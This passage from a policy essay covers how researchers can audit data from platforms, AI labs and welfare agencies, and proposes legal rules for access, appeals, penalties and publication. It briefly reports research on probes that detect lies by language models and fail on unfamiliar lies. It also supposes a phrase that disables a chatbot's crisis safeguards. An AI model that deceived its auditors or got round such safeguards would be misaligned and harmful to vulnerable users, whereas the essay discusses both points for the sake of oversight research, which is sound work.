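The mistake added about three percentage points. The 100-share minimum, a deliberate and well-documented rule, had a larger effect. It caused most of the remaining gap because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they view. Both distortions made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests that the missing users were an honest error. They also show why researchers need outside data even when they trust the company.

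### How to check a holder's honesty

Researchers can test whether an official dataset is complete by collecting some of the same material independently. In an invented example, they use test accounts to save 1,000 posts as ordinary users would see them, then look for those posts in the platform's research tool and find 507. Coverage is 50.7%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.507 × 0.493 / 1,000), or about three percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 48% and 54%.

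That margin accounts only for chance, and it holds only if the posts are close to a random sample of what users see. Posts collected from one account with one set of interests aren't, so researchers should use many accounts. They should also wait until the tool's normal delay has passed, and check some of the "missing" posts by hand in case the matching failed.

An overall figure can also hide a bias in what is missing:

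| Type of post | Seen independently | Found in the tool | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Other | 800 | 447 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 51% |

Anyone using this tool would underestimate how much political content people see. In the real audit of Instagram and TikTok, political posts also disappeared from TikTok faster than other posts. Publishing evidence of such gaps may lead a company to fix them. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes an earlier audit that found wrong and missing data in TikTok's tool, and says the company appeared to fix the problem in September 2024.

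Test accounts can't show what real people say to a chatbot, but users can donate their own records. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people, who used their GDPR right of access to download their ChatGPT histories and received $5 each for donating them. The histories contained about 825,000 exchanges, each a prompt and a reply. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a larger group, 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

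Donors aren't typical users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, and 61% of the donors were men. People may also hold back the conversations that embarrass them most. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that donated transcripts from companion chatbots don't show how the user or the company had set up the chatbot. The downloaded file also comes from OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent of the company. Researchers could check whether the download is complete by having some donors record their conversations in the browser for a few weeks.

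Researchers can also plant records to check how much the official data covers. For example, they could hold 200 ordinary-looking conversations with a chatbot, each containing a different made-up phrase, and later search the data for those phrases. If they find 150, coverage is 75%, give or take six points. They shouldn't tell the company which accounts are theirs until it has delivered the data, because it could take special care with those accounts. They also need an exact count, since the noise from the earlier example could easily turn a true count of 200 into 100 or 300. An exact count of planted records wouldn't harm anyone's privacy, because the researchers wrote the conversations.

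Outsiders with no data of their own can compare two of the holder's datasets. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both datasets, so this is weaker evidence than an outside source would provide, but two datasets that large would be hard to fake consistently.

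### Chat logs and welfare decisions

For chat logs, researchers can combine several of these methods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied the donated logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers needed the full text to see how the conversations developed, but 19 volunteers can't show how common the problem is. Researchers could then write a program that recognises the same patterns, have the lab run it on all its logs, and publish the number of people affected with noise added. Planted conversations would help to check whether the lab had searched all the logs.

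A government decision system needs slightly different checks. Suppose a welfare office gives researchers a file of everyone its software flagged for investigation. The researchers could ask claimants to request their own records and donate them, then check whether the file includes every donor who was flagged. Planting invented claims would be risky, because a false claim may be a crime and could waste an official's time. The office or its auditor would have to agree to the test and set it up so that nobody received any money.

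Researchers could also run the software on pairs of invented people who differ in one respect, as the reporters did with copies of Rotterdam's data. But the researchers need to know that they are testing the version the office uses. The office could record the software's hash with each decision, and an enclave could prove that the hash was correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this technology to AI that helps to judge grant applications. Such a proof wouldn't show whether officials followed the software's advice. Researchers can learn that only from records of the final decisions.

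### Matching the access to the question

Researchers can save time, and avoid some arguments about secrecy, by asking only for the access their question needs.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How many people ask a chatbot about suicide each month? | Totals, with noise |
| Do investigators find fraud equally often among the men and women a model flags? | Totals by group, with little or no noise if the groups are small |
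| How does a chatbot respond to someone whose delusions grow over several months? | Raw records of whole conversations |
| Did a lab know about a failure before it released a model? | Raw records, such as incident reports and emails |
| Does being a woman raise a person's fraud score? | Power to run the system on chosen cases |
| Could a model help with a cyberattack if someone removed its safeguards? | Power to run it without safeguards, and perhaps to fine-tune it |

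Researchers who can run a system still have to decide how much of its internals they need to see. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small programs, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

The first audit measured how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes improved the results much more than access to the model's internals did. This makes sense because the audit compares the model's average outputs for each group, which an auditor can measure from outside.

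In the second audit, the probe had to detect when a developer passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It did better with access to more of the model's internal signals. The first two audits used small models that Goyal and colleagues had built for the purpose, so the results may not carry over to a lab's largest models.

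For the third audit, they trained probes on four open language models to recognise lies, and scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, probes without access to internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. Probes with access to a single layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to more layers improved scores very little.

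A lab that refuses full white-box access could therefore offer access to one layer and still make a lie test much better. But the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, even with full access and the most data. For some kinds of lies, extra access made the results worse. An evaluator would need varied examples of lying as well as access to the model, and a good score on familiar lies would be poor evidence that a model was honest.

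## How could a law prevent routine obstruction?

A company that doesn't want outside scrutiny can refuse to use these tools, or set them up to reveal little. A law therefore needs a rule for each stage at which access can fail. Britain has a good opportunity to write such rules, because its ministers have not yet used their power to open online services to researchers.

Regulations under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 can create formal "researcher access notices" to companies, allow fees and appeals, and let a regulator enter premises, inspect and audit. They can also impose fines, create criminal offences and set up a new body to run the scheme. An independent taskforce on social media data recommended such a body in September 2026 (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The body could accredit researchers, manage secure access and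 give researchers and platforms a single point of contact.

### Rules for AI labs

| Stage | Rule | Tried or only proposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Accredit people for their training and conduct, whoever employs them | Partly tried: the DSA's public-data route requires no affiliation | Newcomers have no record to judge |
| Scope | A minimum list of data | Proposed | The list goes out of date |
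| Decision | An independent decision-maker who gives written reasons | In force: the DSA's internal-data route | Staff and time |
| Decision | A tribunal that rules within 28 days | Tried for building disputes, not for data | Rushed rulings on technical questions |
| Delivery | A fixed date, and a fund that companies pay into | EU fees pay for supervision, not for research | Higher costs for companies |
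| Completeness | A signed statement, outside checks and fines | British ministers could require these but haven't | Fines for honest mistakes |
| Publication | A right to publish after a short security check | In the EU code of practice, for evaluators whom labs choose | Some flaws become public before the lab fixes them |

Eligibility should depend on how people handle data. In *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, a 2025 report, Ofcom suggests that an intermediary could accredit researchers based on their affiliation, data-handling credentials and previous conduct. Dropping affiliation would let in freelance journalists and small charities, and Ofcom warns that high barriers to entry may exclude smaller organisations. The British Act leaves room for this, since it defines independent research simply as research that isn't carried out on behalf of a regulated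 company. Researchers with no track record could start with less sensitive data, or work under someone already accredited.

Applicants also need a chance to correct formal mistakes. In *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) report sending requests for internal data to the regulators of all 27 EU countries in 2024, before the detailed rules existed. They got no meaningful data, and one regulator said it couldn't accept requests in a foreign language. Documents in the wrong language also counted against Goanta and Iamnitchi's application two years later. Giving applicants ten days to supply a translation would take almost no effort.

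If the law set a minimum list of data, researchers would not have to guess what a company records. A lab's list could include the results of all its safety tests, records of how often its safeguards activated, samples of conversations, the results of experiments on users and reports of serious incidents. It should cover models that the lab uses only internally. The law should also state that "data" includes documents, since Annabell found that companies exploited the DSA's lack of a definition.

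Researchers should keep the right to ask for more than the list contains. They already have this right in the EU, where a company that says it doesn't have the data must suggest an alternative (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025, *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*). But companies have a fair complaint about vague limits. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, a post on the tech-industry blog Project DISCO, calls the scope of the British power potentially very broad. A specific list would partly answer that complaint, because companies would know what to prepare.

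Who decides on access matters most, and an intermediary isn't enough on its own. In one of Ofcom's models, the intermediary runs the interface to data that companies choose to make available, but can't force them to release a particular dataset. In another, it passes specific requests to the company, and the two assess each request together. A company that refused an accredited researcher would have to justify the refusal in detail, and the researcher could appeal to the intermediary. Neither model would prevent obstruction unless the intermediary's decision bound the company, as a regulator's order does under the DSA. Ofcom hasn't costed the models in detail but warns that any intermediary could be expensive and complex to run.

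Appeals also have to be quick, and British construction law offers a model. Since 1998, either side in most building contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser has to comply straight away but can reopen the case in court later. A ruling about data is harder to reverse than one about money, because nobody can return a secret they have read. A tribunal for data could reduce this problem by ordering access in a secure research environment, which it could shut down if a court later reversed the ruling.

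### Should silence count as consent?

Some FOI laws set a deadline after which a request counts as approved. Under Spain's national law, a request counts as refused if the authority hasn't answered within a month, but in Catalonia it counts as approved. Mir (2019), in *El silenci administratiu en els procediments d’accés a la informació pública*, explains that this difference matters less than one might expect because Catalonia's appeal body for information requests, GAIP, holds that access depends on whether a legal exemption applies. GAIP invites anyone who gets no answer to complain, whether the law treats silence as approval or refusal.

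So people in Catalonia may still have to complain to get their records. GAIP's *Resolució 215/2019* (2019) concerns someone who asked Barcelona's city council in November 2018 about the licensing and use of premises, and complained in March 2019 that it hadn't answered. GAIP's *Resolució 614/2023* (2023) upheld a complaint against the town of Lliçà de Vall, which hadn't answered a request about staff recruitment. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a council can ignore both a request and the rule that automatically approves it.

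Automatic approval works better when the researcher can act without the holder's help. If a lab misses the deadline for checking a draft paper, the researcher can publish it. If a platform doesn't answer an application to scrape public posts, the researcher can start scraping, provided the law also bars the platform from blocking them.

The same rule would be dangerous for private conversations, because an overworked regulator could release thousands of people's chats just by missing a deadline. It would be safer to send the case to the tribunal if the regulator is late, and to take away the company's right to object if the company is late. The European Commission's regulation has a mild version of the rule for late companies. If a company objects to an order and then doesn't answer the regulator's questions in time, the regulator decides without the answers.

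### Getting complete data and publishing the results

Companies that know in advance what they must provide should be able to deliver it within about two weeks of an order. The EU regulation sets no maximum delivery time, but it requires the company to notify the regulator within three working days of giving access. Whoever runs a secure environment must also document that researchers will have enough computing power for their project. These rules help prevent companies from granting access that researchers can't use. Smart Data Research UK's *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026) goes further by proposing a trusted repository, not hosted by the companies, for the most sensitive platform data.

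Companies could pay for much of this. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their profits. With a research levy of 0.01% of revenue, a lab that takes in €50 billion a year would pay €5 million. An independent research council should distribute the money so that neither labs nor ministers choose the projects. The British Act also allows charging applicants fees, but these could shut out small organisations.

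To discourage gaps in the data, a law could require a senior manager to sign a statement listing everything the company left out and why. The fine needed to deter a false statement depends on how likely outsiders are to catch it. Suppose leaving out awkward data is worth €5 million to a company, and outsiders have a one in ten chance of noticing. The fine must exceed €50 million (5 / 0.1) to make honesty the cheaper choice. If independent checks raise the chance to one in two, a fine of just over €10 million is enough. Regulators can therefore set lower fines if researchers are free to collect comparison data.

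The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 1% of turnover for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information, and a new law could have a similar penalty for data given to researchers. A company that reports its own honest mistake and corrects the data quickly should pay little or nothing, because otherwise companies will hide their mistakes.

It also helps if the company doesn't know what the researchers hope to find. A draft of the EU regulation required applicants to include a project abstract, which Seiling and colleagues report raised concerns that platforms might tamper with the data. The final version asks for less, and the application portal gives researchers more control over who sees what.

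A law could give a lab ten working days before publication to identify passages that would help an attacker or reveal personal data. The lab should have no say over the researcher's conclusions. An independent reviewer would decide any dispute over a passage, and the researcher could publish everything else immediately. Ten days is a third of what the EU code of practice normally allows and may be too short to fix a serious flaw, so the reviewer would need to be able to hold back a particular passage for longer.

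### Rules for public bodies

FOI laws already let anyone apply and publish, so the main weaknesses in public bodies are missing records, vendors' secrecy and slow appeals.

Contracts are the best place to deal with vendors, because a government can refuse to buy a system that it can't inspect. A useful contract would require the vendor to:

- give the agency its test reports, including error rates for different groups;
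- let outside researchers run the system on invented cases, under supervision;
- keep a record of every version and when the agency used it;
- accept that test results are public, except for details that would help people cheat.

In 2020, Amsterdam introduced standard terms that require suppliers to explain their algorithms and open them to audits. A group supported by the European Commission has since published model clauses for public buyers across the EU, but nobody has to use them.

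The last item on the list is essential, because without it an agency can withhold the results, as some did with Fraudcaster, the American benefit-fraud program. Some vendors may charge more or decline to bid, and a small council has little power to insist. A national purchasing body could negotiate the terms once for everyone. Even then, if contracts last five years and end at evenly spaced dates, only 40% will contain the new terms after two years, unless agencies renegotiate the rest.

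A duty to keep records would have to include a duty to create them. New Zealand's Public Records Act of 2005 requires public offices to create and maintain full and accurate records of their work, and American federal agencies have had a similar duty since 1950. Such general duties are easy to neglect, as Brauneis and Goodman's requests to US agencies suggest. A law on AI could be more specific and forbid agencies to use a system for decisions about people until they have recorded its purpose, its test results and who approved it. Agencies should also log each time an official overrides the system.

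Agencies could keep the chatbot prompts that contributed to a decision for as long as they keep the record of that decision, and delete the rest after a few months. Keeping every prompt officials type would fill the archives with trivia and claimants' private details, and might drive staff to use chatbots on their own phones.

A narrower trade-secret exemption would help with contracts that are already in force. Idaho passed a law in 2019 on the tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. It opens the data and records used to build and validate these tools to public inspection, and stops vendors from citing trade secrets to withhold this material from defendants. A broader version could cover every system that helps make decisions about individuals. It could guarantee access to error rates, input variables and results by group, while protecting source code if the vendor showed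 that disclosure would cause specific harm. For fraud-detection systems, the guarantee would need an exception for variables that people could easily manipulate.

A body that hears appeals needs enough staff as well as binding powers. Chile's transparency council has handled appeals since 2009. It received a record 14,429 cases in 2025 and resolved more than 13,000, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Balance histórico 2025* (2026). About 84% were complaints that a public body had not answered, had refused or had given an incomplete reply. Britain's ICO received about a quarter fewer in its latest year, though Britain has more than three times as many people. Chile's council shows that an independent body can decide disputes on this scale, although the figures don't cover how long people waited or how many got their records.

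### Where the objections succeed

The danger of model theft is a good reason not to give every qualified researcher a right to a lab's weights, because a leaked copy could spread permanently and no fine would undo that. The law could instead give accredited researchers a right to test released models on a large scale, with a safe harbour from bans and lawsuits. Only a few licensed evaluators, working on the lab's own computers, would be able to fine-tune models, see their internal signals or test versions without safeguards. University teams would depend on those evaluators to answer some important questions, such as whether a model is hiding an ability, so the teams should be able to submit experiments for the evaluators to run.

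For internal data, the EU regulation largely removes companies' common argument that privacy law forbids them to share data. It states that the DSA creates a legal obligation to share what an order specifies, which is a lawful ground for processing personal data under the GDPR. It also states that the rules meet the GDPR's conditions for sensitive data. In Britain, the regulations can't require anything that breaks data protection law, but the Act says that the duty to share must be taken into account when deciding whether a requirement would break it. Ofcom adds that many services already give other companies access to users' data, or to insights from it, for advertising.

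Lawful sharing can still hurt people. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide attempt may be recognisable from the details even without a name. Researchers should therefore analyse such conversations only in a secure environment and publish no quotations that could identify anyone. These limits would make it harder to share evidence with colleagues who want to check the work, but that loss is smaller than the harm of exposing someone.

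Trade secrets deserve similar protection against publication, but researchers should still be able to examine them. When a company says that access would endanger its secrets, the EU regulation sensibly requires the regulator to consider whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far security measures would reduce it.

American law makes disclosure harder. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. Monsanto could have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Congress should therefore specify, before labs file anything, what will become public. Even then, if the law forces a lab to file secrets and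 gives it nothing in return, the lab could argue that its case differs from Monsanto's.

The US Constitution's protection of free speech also limits what a law can make companies say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that those parts probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. Courts are more lenient when a law requires companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services.

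An American law should therefore require labs to hand over existing logs and test results, not to write essays on subjects such as a chatbot's political bias. Labs could still claim that handing records to a critic is compelled speech, and it is hard to predict how the courts would rule. The law probably could not impose automatic penalties either. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the city could not punish hotel owners for refusing to show their guest registers without first giving them a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. A fast tribunal would give labs that chance.

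Regulators can also get more work than they can handle. In the Basque Country, complaints about access to information rose by 274% in 2025, according to *Memoria 2025*, the annual report of CVAIP, the commission that decides them. The commission received 294 complaints between September and December, 195 of them from two sources. One person filed 106 identical complaints in one day. The law should let regulators group identical complaints and limit how many applications one team can have open at a time.

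Specialist applications need a different remedy because each one takes so much work. Suppose researchers submit 600 a year, about as many as respondents to the Irish survey planned, and each application takes an official 15 working days. If officials work 220 days a year, the regulator would need about 41 of them. Reusable accreditation and standard data requests could reduce that number considerably. If the government won't pay for enough staff, the regulator should publish its priorities and admit fewer projects rather than accept them all and miss deadlines.

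Evaluators who depend on labs for work may go easy on them. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories polluted less. A regulator could assign licensed evaluators to AI labs in the same way, though random assignment would be harder because few organisations are qualified and some of them would have conflicts of interest.

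Finally, a government could use access powers against companies or people it dislikes. It could approve only projects likely to embarrass a particular lab, or the police could ask a friendly researcher for chat logs. The law should forbid researchers from passing personal data to the police or other agencies, and give whoever approves projects a fixed term that ministers can't cut short.

The British Act gives researchers weak protection against obstruction by ministers. Ministers can choose who runs the scheme. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first regulations, but later ones stand unless either House votes to annul them. A future minister could therefore exclude an unwelcome group of researchers with little debate. Putting the main eligibility rules and the right of appeal in an Act of Parliament would make this harder, but no law can fully protect researchers from a government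 with a large majority.

### A request about chatbot users in distress

Suppose two researchers at a Dutch university want to know how ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide. They ask for 20,000 conversations in which its safeguards detected a user in distress, all from a three-month period, along with records of what the safeguards did and the results of any experiments with crisis messages.

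Researchers also need conversations that the safeguards did not flag, or they won't see the cases the safeguards missed. If one in 1,000 of these conversations involves a user in distress (an invented rate), a random sample of 200,000 will contain about 200 missed cases. The other roughly 199,800 are irrelevant to the study, so software should search the sample in a secure environment and show the researchers only the likely cases. The researchers will overlook some cases this way, but they won't have to read so many other people's private chats.

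Under the DSA, the researchers can apply from January 2027. OpenAI may object that conversations without a web search fall outside the designation, and that its experiments are trade secrets. The table compares how long the project could take under the DSA and under a law that contains the rules above. It converts every five working days to seven calendar days, and assumes that the regulator approves the request and the company uses every chance to object.

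| Step | DSA | Stricter law |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 112 | 56 |
| Company objects | 15 | 14 |
| Regulator (DSA) or tribunal rules on the objection | 15 | 28 |
| Company asks for mediation, and mediation takes place | 91 | None |
| Company delivers the data | 30 (assumed) | 14 |
| Researchers check that it is complete | 14 (assumed) | 14 |
| Researchers analyse it and write their paper | 120 (assumed) | 120 (assumed) |
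| Lab checks the draft for security risks | None | 14 |
| Total | 397 | 260 |

The data would arrive after 263 days under the DSA and after 112 under the stricter law. Allowing 56 days for the first decision is ambitious but realistic, since American statistical agencies take about as long when only one of them has to approve a project. If OpenAI didn't object, the totals would fall to 276 and 218 days, so the stricter law helps most when a company resists.

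The timeline in the DSA column is optimistic. Seiling and colleagues give 175 working days as the procedure's upper limit, though 30 of those are calendar days. The regulator can extend the first step, and no request had got through it by mid-September 2026. A lawsuit could delay either version further.

Under the stricter law, the researchers would already be accredited, and the minimum list would cover conversations and safeguard records whether or not ChatGPT had searched the web. The regulator would approve the request on day 56. OpenAI could dispute the experiments, but it would have to deliver everything else by day 70. If the tribunal ruled for the researchers on day 98, OpenAI would have to deliver the experiments by day 112.

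The researchers would then look for test conversations they had planted earlier. If any were missing, OpenAI would have to explain the gap or supply the missing data, and a false statement could lead to a fine. If the finished paper described a phrase that reliably turns off the crisis response, OpenAI could ask the reviewer to hold back the exact wording until it had fixed the flaw. The existence of the phrase and the safeguards' failure rate would still be published on day 260.

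### A request about a fraud model

A request to a British benefits agency would start faster but could stall for longer. Suppose a journalist asks for the error rates, broken down by age and sex, of a model that flags claimants for fraud checks. The agency refuses after 28 days, citing law enforcement and the vendor's commercial interests. An internal review takes another 56 days. The journalist then complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which, if delays are the same as in May 2026, takes about 243 days to assign the complaint. Nobody outside the agency looks at the refusal until about day 327, and the agency may then reply that only the vendor has the figures.

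Under the rules for public bodies, the agency would have received the figures before it started using the model. If it still refused on day 28, the journalist could go straight to the ICO. The ICO would have 56 days to decide and the agency would have 14 days to comply, so the figures would arrive by day 98. The agency could withhold the exact score that triggers an investigation, since claimants might use it to avoid detection.

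The journalist could then ask a university team to test the model on pairs of invented claimants who differ only in age or sex. FOI law gives no right to run such a test, but the vendor's contract would. If the agency had 28 days to arrange a supervised session, the test could take place by day 126. The team could publish the results without the vendor's approval, after removing anything that would help people cheat.
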